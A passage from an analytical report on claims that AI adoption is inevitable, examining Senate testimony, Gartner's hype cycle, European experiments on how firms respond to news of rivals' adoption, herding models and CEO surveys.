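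Leach was looking for industry influence and quotes representative statements instead of counting them, so the study shows that people at the hearings made these claims but not how often. According to the abstract, participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry. Leach lists eight witnesses purely from that industry and another five with present or past ties to it, which is a smaller majority than "overwhelmingly" implies.

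William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told the senators, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." He argued that anyone can obtain the algorithms and send software anywhere. NVIDIA would lose sales if governments limited AI's spread. Senator Cory Booker used the same image, and Leach treats this as part of a pattern of senators taking up the industry's ideas. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get the image from Dally's testimony, and both were probably repeating a stock phrase.

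The claims about benefits are better evidence that senators picked up ideas from witnesses. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, gave curing cancer as an example of AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification about current systems.

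Blumenthal also discussed a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two of its signatories, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified that day. "I don't think it's going to happen," Blumenthal said of a pause, comparing AI development to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers. Leach argues that this belief led Blumenthal to give up on legislation that would slow or meaningfully shape AI, although he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

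The quotation supports a narrower conclusion. Complaining about a lack of law enforcers is a call for law, and the third hearing was about legislating on AI. Because of his belief, Blumenthal seems to have ruled out slowing development, which left him with rules for companies that went ahead. Christina Montgomery of IBM had recommended something similar at the first hearing, where she asked Congress to regulate the deployment of AI in specific uses rather than the technology itself. Under such rules, a firm that deploys AI would carry more of the responsibility for it.

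Leach finds that industry witnesses contradicted themselves by describing AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that strict regulation would stall it. The two claims are compatible if the witnesses meant that regulation would stall AI in America while other countries carried on. But the forecast would then depend on what other governments decide, so it would no longer hold regardless of anyone's decisions.

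### Critics who spread the claim

People who fear AI can also spread the belief that nothing will stop it. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifesto-like texts: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity; one by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI to advance as fast as possible; and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on AI's present harms to marginalised communities. Each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy, which is respectively a global off-switch, free markets, or community control over research. Manifestos tend to be stark, and one per camp is a small sample, but the resemblance is notable because these groups agree on little else.

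MIRI's forecast includes an "unless" because MIRI believes that governments acting together could halt the technology. It means the forecast as a warning and hopes it will help prevent the outcome it predicts. A company's board, which has no such power, hears that the leading laboratories are racing and that no single company can stop them. It may conclude, as it would from a sales pitch, that adoption is inevitable.

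Audétat gives two older examples of critical stories that helped the ideas they described. In 1923 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane predicted pregnancy outside the body by 1950. His lecture is famous because his friend Aldous Huxley mocked it in the novel *Brave New World*. In a 1914 novel, H. G. Wells imagined a war fought with atomic bombs. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1933 while fleeing Germany, and it encouraged him to warn that someone had to build such a bomb before the Nazis did.

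### How consultants and analysts influence purchases

Consultancies sell help with adopting technology, so they gain when clients fear they are falling behind. Their figures also spread well beyond their clients. Leach, a critic of the inevitability claim, opens by repeating McKinsey's estimate that about 78% of American businesses use AI for at least one purpose. That is roughly four times the share the Census Bureau found in April 2026. Different samples and wording may explain the gap, but a director who has seen only McKinsey's number will think that non-users are a small minority.

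Industry analysts have a more direct influence, because companies consult them while choosing a product. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, studied Gartner, the largest analyst firm in information technology. One of the researchers spent almost a year watching an English council choose a system for managing its dealings with residents. The favourite was a supplier that nobody at the council had heard of, so an IT manager telephoned Gartner. Its analysts in Britain and the United States did not know the supplier either, and Gartner wrote that the proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests. The supplier replied that Gartner had no category for its kind of product. Another Gartner analyst then met the supplier, was impressed, and advised the council not to read too much into the firm's earlier unfamiliarity with it, but the council still dropped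 the supplier.

Some staff had been nervous from the start, so Gartner may have given them an argument more than it changed anyone's mind. But the case shows that analysts can influence a purchase by how they divide a market into categories, even if they forecast nothing. If they create a category for AI claims software, an insurer that consults them will see those products together and may never see a simpler system that would be enough.

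Gartner also ranks suppliers on its Magic Quadrant, a chart with one axis for "completeness of vision" and the other for "ability to execute". Pollock and Williams heard a Gartner analyst tell IT managers that these two scores should make up about half of their criteria. He explained that most packages had similar functions by then and that a buyer was entering a long partnership with the supplier. Judging suppliers partly on vision gives them a reason to make ambitious claims about the future. A supplier that doubts whether its customers need AI could score worse than a rival that promises it.

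Suppliers contest these rankings fiercely, and as many as 17 people may review a controversial Gartner document before it appears. Gartner's broad predictions face less scrutiny. In 1996, one of its analysts predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. About ten years later, he went through his old forecasts before an audience of more than 200 at an annual conference, and few people raised their hands to say that this one had come true. He then asked who had courses taught partly online, saw a few more hands, and said that part of it was coming. The audience laughed along, and he went on to the next forecast.

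Pollock and Williams conclude that such loose predictions have only a brief influence, while the influence of categories lasts. They describe the influence of rankings, which Gartner reassesses every year, as fairly strong but contested. If they are right, a headline forecast that 80% of firms will soon use AI may fade, as the consultant's 70% forecast did in the model industry, and the category in which a firm looks for its software could matter for longer.

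### The hype cycle

Gartner's best-known forecasting tool is the hype cycle, a curve that traces the attention and hopes a technology attracts over time. ACT Wiki's *Gartner Hype Cycle* lists five phases: an innovation trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope of enlightenment, and a plateau of productivity, where mainstream users adopt the technology. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) told Gartner's clients that the curve would help them decide when to adopt. Gartner still describes it as a view of how a technology "will evolve over time", and suggests that bold companies move early while moderate ones insist on a cost-benefit analysis first.

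The curve always ends at the plateau. Gartner's charts can mark a technology as likely to become obsolete before it gets there, but a company that plans by the shape of the curve may still ask only when to adopt, not whether to. Joly objects that the curve makes disappointment look natural, so nobody has to answer for the promises that caused it. The curve also makes failure hard to recognise, because if the insurer's AI pilot goes badly, the curve implies that the company should wait, whether the product is immature or useless. Gartner does warn that risky investments don't always pay off, but a client can take that as a warning about moving too early.

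The evidence for the curve is thin. Pollock and Williams quote Arie Rip, who called it a "folk-theory" in 2006 because people widely used and copied it even though it was "not an object of systematic research". Scholars' observations since the 1990s fit it poorly. Borup and Konrad report that expectations can collapse several times in the same field. Audétat finds that fields that disappoint usually lose attention and money, and thinks these cases probably far outnumber the ventures that reach the market. ACT Wiki names blockchain and the metaverse among recent technologies that the mainstream never adopted.

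These are examples and informed judgements, not a count. A proper test would take every technology Gartner placed on the curve in a given year, including those it later removed, and count how many reached the plateau. Looking only at today's successes would leave out the technologies that never recovered and make the curve seem more reliable than it is.

The hype cycle describes expectations, though it is easy to confuse with the J-curve found among AI adopters, which describes firms' performance.

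### The speakers may be right

A financial interest in a forecast does not make it false or the forecaster insincere. People who expect AI to spread tend to invest in it or build companies around it because of that belief, and then they profit from saying so. Some people with no AI product to sell speak in similar terms. Russell, who had signed the letter asking for a pause, told the Senate that AI's potential value was "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward".

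The forecasts have also held up fairly well. The laboratories did not pause, and reported use of AI by firms has kept rising. OpenAI's leaders gave reasons in 2023 that outsiders could check, namely that superintelligence was becoming cheaper to build each year and that more organisations were trying to build it. Nieborg and colleagues reply that a claim of inevitability would require knowing every possible choice and course of action, which nobody can. This is a good objection to the word "inevitable", but a forecaster can correctly predict what most companies will do without knowing every option they had.

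A forecast can be sincere and correct and still help bring about what it predicts. Blumenthal chaired a subcommittee that could have argued for a pause, so his prediction was partly about his own conduct. Van Lente similarly argued that Moore's law, the 1960s prediction that microchips would keep growing more complex at a steady rate, held because the industry believed it and invested accordingly. Pollock and Williams accept that point but warn against assuming that any vision will come true if enough trusted people repeat it, since engineers still have to make the technology work and customers have to find a use for it.

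These statements support fewer conclusions about companies than they may seem to. Dally was talking about software that anyone can copy, Blumenthal about laboratories, and OpenAI's leaders about superintelligence. All of them could be right even if most insurers still had people settling insurance claims.

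## How firms respond to news that rivals are adopting

Claims that AI adoption is inevitable can affect deployment through competition only if firms act on what they believe about their rivals. Economists have tested whether firms do this in three European experiments. In each, they told randomly chosen firms how many similar firms had adopted new technology and compared them with firms that were told nothing.

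Cullen and colleagues ran their experiment in the Bank of Italy's annual business survey in spring 2025, and 3,079 firms with at least 20 employees answered the main questions. Baumann and colleagues used a survey that the European Central Bank and the European Commission run in twelve euro-area countries. According to the trial's registration, *Innovation Across Borders*, the fieldwork ran from 19 November to 15 December 2025. More than half of the 3,316 firms they analysed had fewer than 15 employees. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) used a large German survey and followed the firms over time to see whether they later adopted AI.

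### What firms believe about their rivals

Cullen and colleagues compared each firm's guess about its rivals' use of robots and AI with what companies of the same size and sector had reported a year earlier. Among firms that had not seen the measured share, 93% guessed at least 2.5 percentage points too low and 5% guessed that much too high. The average guess was 24.6 points too low.

Firms in the twelve-country experiment also underestimated their peers' adoption, guessing on average that 16% of similar firms in their own country had invested in AI by June 2025, about 14 percentage points below the measured share. Their guesses had almost no relation to how much firms in their country invested. Firms in every country believed that Germany, France and Italy were ahead of their own, although six of the twelve countries had a higher share of investing firms than the average for those three.

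These findings fit poorly with the idea that hype has already convinced firms that everyone is adopting AI. If directors believed what they heard at conferences, they should have overestimated how many rivals had adopted it. Expectations of future adoption were also modest. In the twelve countries, firms that received no figures expected 24% of their domestic peers to invest in AI over the following year. The corresponding Italian firms expected 19.3% of their rivals to be using AI or robots by 2027. Hype may still have raised these expectations, since nobody knows what firms would have believed without it.

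The Italian firms planned to adopt AI at a much higher rate than they expected of their rivals. Of the firms that received no figures, 52% planned to use generative AI by 2027 and 48% predictive AI. Even if the firms with no plans for generative AI had expected none of their rivals to adopt any AI, those with such plans would have expected an average of only 37% of rivals to do so. Most of the firms planning to use generative AI therefore probably had a reason other than believing that most of their competitors would adopt AI. They may have feared a few leading rivals or thought that AI would be useful.

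How much firms underestimate AI adoption depends on which survey is used. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) reports official statistics showing that 19.95% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. That is only four percentage points above the average guess in the twelve-country experiment, though the experiment concerned investment in AI rather than use, and the two surveys cover different countries and firm sizes. Some of the shares measured in the experiment were also based on very few firms, in one case only three.

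In Italy, the measured share included firms that had not yet adopted but planned to by the end of 2024, and some of them may have missed that date. Cullen and colleagues argue that adoption probably kept rising in early 2025, which would mean that firms underestimated it by more than was measured. Most firms probably did guess too low, but it is unclear by how much. If the measured shares were too high, the experiments partly tested how firms respond when a trusted institution exaggerates their rivals' adoption, which would make the experiments closer to a test of inevitability claims.

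### How the news changed firms' plans

Italian firms that saw the measured share expected 27.4% of rivals to be using AI or robots by 2027, compared with 19.3% among firms that did not see it. They were also more likely to plan to use robots themselves by 2027 (44.3% compared with 37.6%, a difference of 6.7 points). The effect was 11.2 points among firms that had most underestimated their rivals' adoption, and a statistically insignificant 3.4 points among the rest.

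The firms' plans for AI hardly changed. The news raised planned use of predictive AI by 2.1 points and lowered planned use of generative AI by 0.2 points, and neither effect was statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect, because the 90% confidence intervals include increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI.

Cullen and colleagues suggest that plans to use AI had less room to grow because more firms already had them. They also point out that firms with robots mostly use them extensively, while most AI use is still experimental. A manufacturer may feel more threatened by a rival's working production line than by a rival's chatbot trial. The experiment's design may also have contributed, because firms saw a single figure for AI and robots combined, which a manufacturer could easily have taken as news about robots.

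Cullen and colleagues tested three technologies, which made it more likely that at least one would show an effect by chance. The 6.7-point difference for robots has a p-value of 0.029, but a simple correction for three tests raises it to 0.087, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is stronger when they account for how wrong each firm had been, because firms with larger errors should respond more.

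That second analysis gives the slope of the reaction function. For each additional percentage point of rivals that a firm expected to adopt AI or robots, its probability of planning to use robots rose by 0.704 points (95% confidence interval about 0.31 to 1.10). Because both quantities concern the share of firms adopting, the slope can be compared with 1, the level at which tipping points become possible. The comparison is imperfect because the expected share covers AI as well as robots. The best estimate is below 1, but the interval extends above it, so a tipping point can't be ruled out.

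For AI the slopes were close to zero, at 0.020 for predictive and 0.066 for generative AI, and both intervals end at about 0.5. In the earlier example, a consultant predicted 70% adoption in an industry that would otherwise settle at 40%, and with a slope close to the one for robots, the forecast raised adoption by 21 points in its first year. With the slope for generative AI, it would raise adoption by only 2 points, or by about 16 at the top of the interval. These slopes are averages, so a particular industry could still have a tipping point, but the Italian results give little reason to expect one for AI.

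In the twelve-country experiment, the news raised planned investment in AI. Firms that heard the figures planned to devote 10.13% of their total investment to AI over the next twelve months, compared with 8.33% among firms that did not. For a firm investing €1 million, that is an extra €18,000. Baumann and colleagues estimate that for each additional percentage point of domestic firms that a firm expected to invest in AI, it raised the planned AI share of its own investment by 0.570 percentage points.

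This slope looks similar to the one for Italian robots, but it cannot be compared with 1 because it relates a share of spending to a share of firms. Suppose an industry has ten insurers, and each puts 10% of its investment into AI once it starts. When one more insurer starts, the share of insurers investing in AI rises by 10 points, but the average share of investment going to AI rises by only 1 point. If each of the others responded by raising its own AI share by 5.7 points, that response would be moderate relative to the 10-point rise but explosive relative to the 1-point rise. Insurers might also infer that rivals who invest in AI are spending more on it than before, so the two measures have no simple conversion.

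The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The Italian analysis measured whether firms planned to use AI at all, while the twelve-country analysis mainly measured how much they planned to spend. When Baumann and colleagues looked at whether firms planned to spend anything on AI, they found no significant effect either. About three quarters of the firms already planned to spend something, which left few to persuade.

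The spending result also comes mainly from firms that already used AI, for which the slope was 0.561. Among non-users, the figures for domestic rivals barely changed what firms expected those rivals to do, so the experiment could not show how non-users would respond if their expectations did change. The evidence therefore suggests that news about rivals leads current users to spend more, but there is much less evidence about non-users, the firms that people usually address when they call adoption inevitable.

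### Rivals at home and abroad

The firms in the twelve-country experiment heard two figures, one for their own country and one for Germany, France and Italy combined. Many firms had misjudged one figure more than the other, so Baumann and colleagues could estimate the two effects separately. The slope for foreign firms was −0.224, not statistically distinguishable from zero but clearly different from the slope for domestic firms.

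Firms raised their forecasts for foreign firms in response to the foreign figure. To a lesser extent, they also raised their forecasts for firms in their own country, apparently because they expected it to catch up. But the figure had no measurable overall effect on what they planned to spend.

Inevitability claims could have less effect than news about domestic rivals, because they often concern the whole world or a few famous companies. If a speech raised expected adoption by one point both at home and abroad, the estimated response would be about 0.35 points, compared with 0.57 if it raised only expected domestic adoption. The estimate for foreign adoption is uncertain, so this reduction may not be real. Still, an insurer in Lisbon would probably respond more to news about three other Portuguese insurers than to a survey of large German ones. How it would respond to news from the United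 States is unknown, because the experiment did not include American firms.

### Competition or learning

The stronger response to domestic rivals could come mainly from competition or mainly from learning. A Portuguese hotel competes mostly with other Portuguese hotels, and it also learns more from them than from foreign ones, because they work under the same laws and hire from the same labour market.

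Both research teams therefore compared markets that differed in concentration, the degree to which a few large firms dominate sales. If competition explains the response, one might expect firms in less concentrated markets to respond more strongly.

| Firms | Slope for planned robot use, Italy (Cullen and colleagues) | Slope for planned AI spending, twelve countries (Baumann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
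| In less concentrated markets | 0.567 | 0.803 |
| In more concentrated markets | 0.734 | 0.418 |
| With a smaller market share (Italy) or lower sales (twelve countries) | 0.929 | 0.835 |
| With a larger market share (Italy) or higher sales (twelve countries) | 0.358 | 0.430 |

The Italian and twelve-country results on market concentration point in opposite directions, and neither is reliable. The Italian difference is not statistically significant. In the twelve-country experiment, the difference between 0.803 and 0.418 is smaller than its standard error of roughly 0.43. The 0.803 estimate is especially doubtful because, in less concentrated markets, the information did too little to separate firms' beliefs about domestic rivals from their beliefs about foreign ones.

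Concentration is also a poor measure of competitive pressure. Two airlines that share a route may watch each other more closely than a thousand restaurants do, even though the airlines' market is far more concentrated. Cullen and colleagues conclude only that competition is probably not the sole channel, because firms in concentrated markets responded too.

Smaller firms had the higher slope in both experiments, though these differences could also be due to chance. This may be because smaller firms are more exposed to competition, or because they tend to have fewer specialists who can judge a technology and so may have more to learn from what other firms do.

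Menkhoff's German experiment gives better evidence on the two channels because it measured what firms thought AI could do for productivity. The registered plan, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), was to divide about 6,000 firms into three equal groups in June 2024. One group received no information. Another read about recent studies that found large productivity gains from generative AI. The third learned how many firms in its industry had been using AI a year earlier.

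After receiving the information, firms raised their estimates of AI's potential to increase productivity, as expected if they learn from others' adoption. But Menkhoff also found that estimates rose among optimists and pessimists alike, and that firms became no more certain of them. In the simplest model of learning, new evidence makes people more certain and leads those who were too optimistic to lower their estimates. The German firms seem instead to have become more hopeful about AI's potential while still finding it hard to judge.

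Firms that already used AI also cut their prices when they learned how many others in their industry used it, presumably because they expected tougher competition. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their business. If they had believed the warning that firms without AI will fail, they should have become more pessimistic, so they more likely took their rivals' adoption as a sign that AI works and could benefit them too.

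The price cuts may be compatible with the ECB's finding that firms making significant use of AI expected their own selling prices to rise by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users did. The ECB compared two groups of firms that may differ in many ways, such as product quality, while Menkhoff measured how similar firms responded to a piece of news. A firm could plan to raise its prices and then drop the plan on learning that its rivals had the same tools.

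The German results suggest that news of rivals' adoption affects firms through both competition and learning, but in different firms. Current users responded as though they faced more competition, while non-users responded as though they had received good news about the technology. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a false impression of rivals' success would mislead non-users mainly by making the technology look better than it is, and experience should eventually correct that impression.

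### From plans to adoption

Only the German experiment has shown what firms did afterwards. Menkhoff found that firms whose beliefs about AI rose because of the information were more likely to have adopted it a year later, provided the person answering the survey had a lot of decision-making authority. This is the best evidence so far that changing beliefs about AI can change adoption.

The result does not show that news of competitors' adoption was enough by itself, because some of the firms had changed their beliefs after reading about productivity studies. The apparent effect of respondents' authority could also partly reflect firm size, since people with a lot of authority may more often work in small firms, where one person can decide quickly. In a large insurer, a claims manager who is convinced that AI is worth buying might still have to persuade the finance director, the IT department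 and the board.

Some of the plans in the Italian results may also have come from people with little influence over the decision. Only 53% of the firms said that a company manager, or someone working closely with one, had helped to complete the questionnaire.

The registration of the Italian trial, *An Experiment on AI Adoption* (Cullen, 2025), describes a second survey about twelve months after the first to check whether the firms had carried out their plans. The researchers also hoped to use employment records, and customs and tax data that could reveal purchases from robot suppliers. They have posted no follow-up results on the registry, and the February 2026 revision of the paper reports only the firms' plans.

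The researchers registered the trial in June 2025, after analysing the first survey, so the registration commits them in advance only for the follow-up. They could choose how to analyse firms' plans after seeing the data, which is another reason to treat the contrast between robots and AI with caution.

It is too early to know what firms in the twelve-country experiment spent. In November and December 2025, they described their plans for the following twelve months, and that period is only now ending.

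Firms may also have reported more ambitious plans because they thought the researchers expected them to. A respondent who has just learned that rivals are ahead may be embarrassed to admit having no plans. Cullen and colleagues reply that such embarrassment should have raised planned AI use as well as planned robot use, but planned AI use did not rise. The twelve-country experiment has no second technology to compare, but its firms responded to domestic figures and not to foreign ones, which embarrassment would not easily explain.

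The experiments also do not test what happens when everyone hears the same news. A firm that received the figures had no reason to think its competitors had received them too. At a conference, an insurer's directors can see their rivals in the audience and may expect them to act on the speech. The speech could therefore have a larger effect than the same information given privately.

### From a statistic to a forecast

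The firms in these experiments received a statistic about similar firms from a survey they were already taking part in, not a vendor's prediction about firms in general.

Firms should give a vendor's prediction less weight than accurate figures, but it could still change their beliefs because it is so much more extreme. In the twelve-country experiment, firms gave the new figure for their own country a weight of 0.35 and their previous belief 0.65. In Italy, the weight on new information was 0.26. Suppose a director expects 24% of rivals to invest in AI and hears a vendor predict 80%. If she gives the prediction a weight of only 0.1, her estimate rises by 5.6 points, to about 30%. By comparison, the accurate figures raised expectations about domestic rivals by 4.3 points on average.

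This calculation assumes that people give a source the same weight however extreme its prediction is, but a director may dismiss anyone who predicts 80%. None of the three experiments shows at what point that happens, because none was designed to give firms an exaggerated forecast.

They also did not test the claim that adoption will happen "whatever anyone decides". A director who hears this may conclude that debating the purchase is pointless, without changing her estimate of how many rivals will adopt. A study of how firms respond to adoption rates would not detect that effect.

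Accurate figures can also reduce planned adoption. In the twelve-country experiment, firms that had overestimated their domestic rivals' investment planned to spend less on AI after learning the measured share. Similar information might lead a company to scale back its plans if inevitability claims had convinced it that nearly all its competitors used AI. Few firms overestimated their rivals' investment in 2025, so the figures raised planned spending overall.

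Cullen et al. and Baumann et al. suggest that governments could use information campaigns to speed up adoption, reasoning that firms invest too little because they underestimate how much their rivals are adopting. But a firm that corrects this mistake may still not know whether AI would benefit its own business. The Italian and twelve-country experiments measured how much firms planned to adopt, not whether they would gain from it. In the twelve-country survey, firms that used AI little or not at all most often cited a lack of usefulness or a lack of skills, and news about rivals doesn't solve either problem.

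## Investors, careers and imitation as reasons to adopt

A water company with a local monopoly doesn't lose customers when water companies elsewhere buy AI, but it may still copy them. Its managers may take those purchases as evidence that the software works. They may also worry about what their board, their investors and their next employer will think if they don't buy it too.

### When firms stop acting on their own trials

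Each firm can have a good reason to copy the others even when they all end up buying a bad product. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed this with a model of people who choose in turn. An informational cascade begins once it makes sense for people to follow earlier choices regardless of their own information.

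Suppose insurers in different countries consider the same claims software one after another. The software is as likely to be worth its price as not, and each insurer runs a trial that gives the right answer 75% of the time. Each insurer can see whether earlier insurers bought the software, but not how their trials went.

The first insurer's trial goes well, so it buys. The second insurer's trial goes badly, but it infers from the first purchase that the first trial went well. The two results cancel out, so it tosses a coin and happens to buy. The third insurer's trial also goes badly, but it sees two purchases and cannot tell that the second came from a coin toss. It calculates a 58% chance that the software is worth buying, so it buys too. Every later insurer will now buy regardless of how its own trial goes, even though two of the first three trials went badly.

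The third and later purchases add no evidence, because those insurers would have bought whatever their own trials showed. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when each trial is right 75% of the time, insurers deciding one after another settle on the right choice 81% of the time. Three insurers that shared their results and followed the majority would be right 84% of the time, so three published trials can be stronger evidence than a thousand purchases.

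Cascades can also prevent adoption. If the first two insurers decline, all later ones will too, however good the software is. Iowa farmers in the 1930s took nine years on average to plant hybrid corn after first hearing of it, and Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a cascade of rejection may explain the delay.

Because a cascade depends on little information, a little more can end it. A single public trial, even one slightly less reliable than an insurer's own, would make the next insurer pay attention to its own results again. If about ten trials as reliable as the insurers' own became public over 1,000 decisions, the chance of settling on the right choice would rise from 81% to 98%. In one New Mexico village, the share of growers using hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because villagers disliked the taste.

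The model also depends on firms having only two options. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Lee showing that people generally reach the right answer if they can choose from a continuous range and others see exactly what they chose. If an insurer spends a little on AI after a poor trial and a lot after a good one, other firms can tell from its spending how the trial went. A survey that reports only whether firms use AI omits this information.

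A claim that adoption is inevitable contains no trial results, so it should not start a cascade among firms that reason as carefully as those in the model. But directors at a conference rarely know how many buyers ran their own trials and how many copied others. If they count forty copied purchases as forty successful trials, they will be much too confident. They may also follow a single famous buyer. In the model, every later firm copies the first if the first is known to have even slightly better information than the rest.

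### The safety of failing together

Managers may also copy others to protect their careers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers sometimes imitate other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. This is bad for society but can be rational for a manager who worries about her reputation.

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, good managers receive useful information and poor ones receive noise, but nobody knows which kind a manager is, not even the manager. Employers judge her by her choice and its result. The model assumes that the same misleading evidence tends to fool all good managers at once. Employers may therefore blame bad luck if two managers make the same mistake, but they have more reason to think that at least one is poor if the two choose differently.

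Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a published comment on the paper, showed that managers may copy each other even without this shared bad luck. Suppose a claims system has a 55% chance of success before anyone tries it. Success would earn an insurer $1 million and failure would cost it $2 million. One insurer runs a trial that is right 75% of the time, gets a good result, and buys, because the chance of success is now 79%. A second insurer's equally reliable trial goes badly, which brings the chance back to 55%. Buying at those odds would lose the second insurer $350,000 on average. But if employers judge its manager only by whether she predicted the outcome correctly, she will buy, because success is still more likely than failure.

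The same concern for reputation can favour caution, since a manager protects herself by refusing AI projects if most people expect them to fail. Calling adoption inevitable can therefore change which choice seems safe, even if she thinks the claim is false, as long as she expects her board to believe it. She may then adopt AI because she would have to explain a decision to wait but not a purchase.

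Managers may also put off abandoning a failing project because quitting would reflect badly on them. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models this behaviour. In the model, when an outside shock forces a few firms to quit, many others quit too, since they can now blend in. If AI projects follow this pattern, adoption figures could stay high after many projects have stopped being worthwhile, and then fall suddenly.

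IT executives may have different career concerns. Lim, Stratopoulos and Wirjanto (2013) argue in *Sustainability of a Firm's Reputation for Information Technology Capability* that these executives try to impress outsiders with their firm's technology, hoping that the board and top managers will give them more standing. An AI system that wins an industry award could help the executive who sponsored it even if it does little for the firm.

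### Investors and technology fashion

Investors can put similar pressure on a whole company. In a theoretical paper, Adam Brandenburger and Ben Polak show that managers who care about the current share price may choose what the stock market favours over what their own better information supports. This can happen even if many well-informed firms face the same decision.

There is some evidence that share prices influence investment in this way. Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues studied cases in which mutual funds had to sell shares because their investors were withdrawing money. The sales pushed down share prices for reasons unrelated to the companies' prospects, but other, similar companies still cut their own investment. The effect was weaker where managers were better informed. If rising prices have the same effect in reverse, enthusiasm for companies that use AI could lead others to invest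 in it. This is only a possibility, because the study concerned falling prices and investment in general.

In 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field become alike partly to be seen as legitimate, meaning properly run, and not only to be efficient. When managers are unsure what works, they copy organisations that seem successful. They also respond to pressure from those they depend on, and hire people who learned the same methods. An insurer might buy AI because investors and job applicants expect a modern insurer to have it.

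*The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (Wang, 2010) measured what companies gained from this kind of approval. Wang collected press coverage and budgets for 109 companies from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003, covering eight technologies that had been fashionable, including e-commerce and data warehouses. Companies that invested more than their peers in these technologies while they were in fashion performed worse the following year but better by the third year, a pattern similar to the J-curve among AI adopters.

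The benefits to reputation and pay came sooner. Each $1 million that a company invested was associated with about $45,000 more in salary and bonus for its chief executive the next year, however the company performed. The company's score in *Fortune* magazine's list of admired companies also rose. Even companies that had not invested scored higher if the press mentioned them in articles about a technology that was becoming popular. A 1% increase in such mentions was associated with a 0.52% higher score the next year, but with no change in performance.

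Companies' reputations did not benefit from technologies whose press coverage had already peaked. This suggests that fashion mattered, since software can still be useful after press coverage declines. But people may also have admired companies for moving early.

These are correlations among very large companies, and a company that is doing well might attract journalists, pay its chief executive more and buy new software at the same time. Some of the estimates also cannot apply to large projects. Wang associates each $1 million of investment with 0.66 points on a reputation scale from 1 to 10, so a $15 million project would add 9.9 points, more than the scale's full range.

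Most of the eight technologies stayed in use after the excitement had passed, whereas many companies had abandoned fashionable management methods such as quality circles. Fashion therefore did not necessarily lead these companies to buy useless technology. The desire for approval may have led them to buy it sooner than they otherwise would have. Still, a chief executive who earns more in the first year and leaves before the third year has less reason than the shareholders to ask whether the technology will pay off.

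### What chief executives say

Many chief executives say they worry about falling behind, but two of the most quoted surveys come from companies that sell AI products. IBM (2025), which also sells consulting, worked with Oxford Economics to survey 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025. Cisco, which sells networking and security products for AI systems, reports the views of 2,500 chief executives in 23 countries in *How CEOs see AI in 2026* (2026). CXO Insight ME's *New Cisco Research* gives more results from that survey, and Capacity Media's *Cisco study warns of AI knowledge gaps among CEOs* covers the previous year's.

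| Survey | What chief executives said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2025 | The risk of falling behind drives investment in "some technologies" before their value is clear | 64% | IBM |
| IBM, 2025 | It is better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology | 37% | IBM |
| Cisco, 2025 | Too little investment in technology is costing them a competitive edge | 53% | Capacity Media |
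| Cisco, 2025 | They are concerned about the opportunity cost of not investing more in technology | Two thirds | Capacity Media |
| Cisco, 2026 | The business is missing out on opportunities because of a lack of investment | 65% | Cisco |
| Cisco, 2026 | AI adoption is mandatory for modern business | 69% | CXO Insight ME |

IBM's 64% is the share of chief executives who agreed with a statement about "some technologies", not AI in particular. It does not measure spending, but two days after IBM published the result, Mousicos (2025) reported it under the title *Most AI Spending Due to Fear of Falling Behind, According to IBM*. In the same survey, 65% of chief executives said their organisation was choosing AI uses based on return on investment, so both fear and expected returns evidently influence many firms.

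Cisco says that the share of chief executives worried about underinvesting in AI rose from 53% to 65% in a year, but the 53% comes from a question about technology in general. Another 2025 question, about the opportunity cost of not investing more, is closer to the 2026 wording. Two thirds of chief executives expressed concern in response to it, so on that comparison the worry barely changed. *CEOs want to ramp up their AI spending as FOMO kicks on* (Davison, 2026) gives different figures for the Cisco survey: the share who were worried rose from 57% to 67%, and 64% called adoption mandatory. These are probably regional results, since the article was written for South African readers and focuses on African chief executives.

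Chief executives may also want to invest more in AI because they are satisfied with it. In Cisco's survey, 60% said AI had exceeded their expectations in 2025. In IBM's survey, chief executives reported that only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return over the previous few years. The surveys asked different questions about different periods, so both results could be right, but they suggest different reasons for spending more.

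It is also unclear what chief executives mean by underinvesting. Anna Tavis, who chairs New York University's human capital management department, raises this problem in Dunham (2026), *Most CEOs fear underinvesting in AI. Here's what they're missing*. She distinguishes buying new systems from helping staff learn new skills, which she thinks matters more. In her view, the American stock market rewards spending on infrastructure but not on people, which would push worried executives towards the products that Cisco sells.

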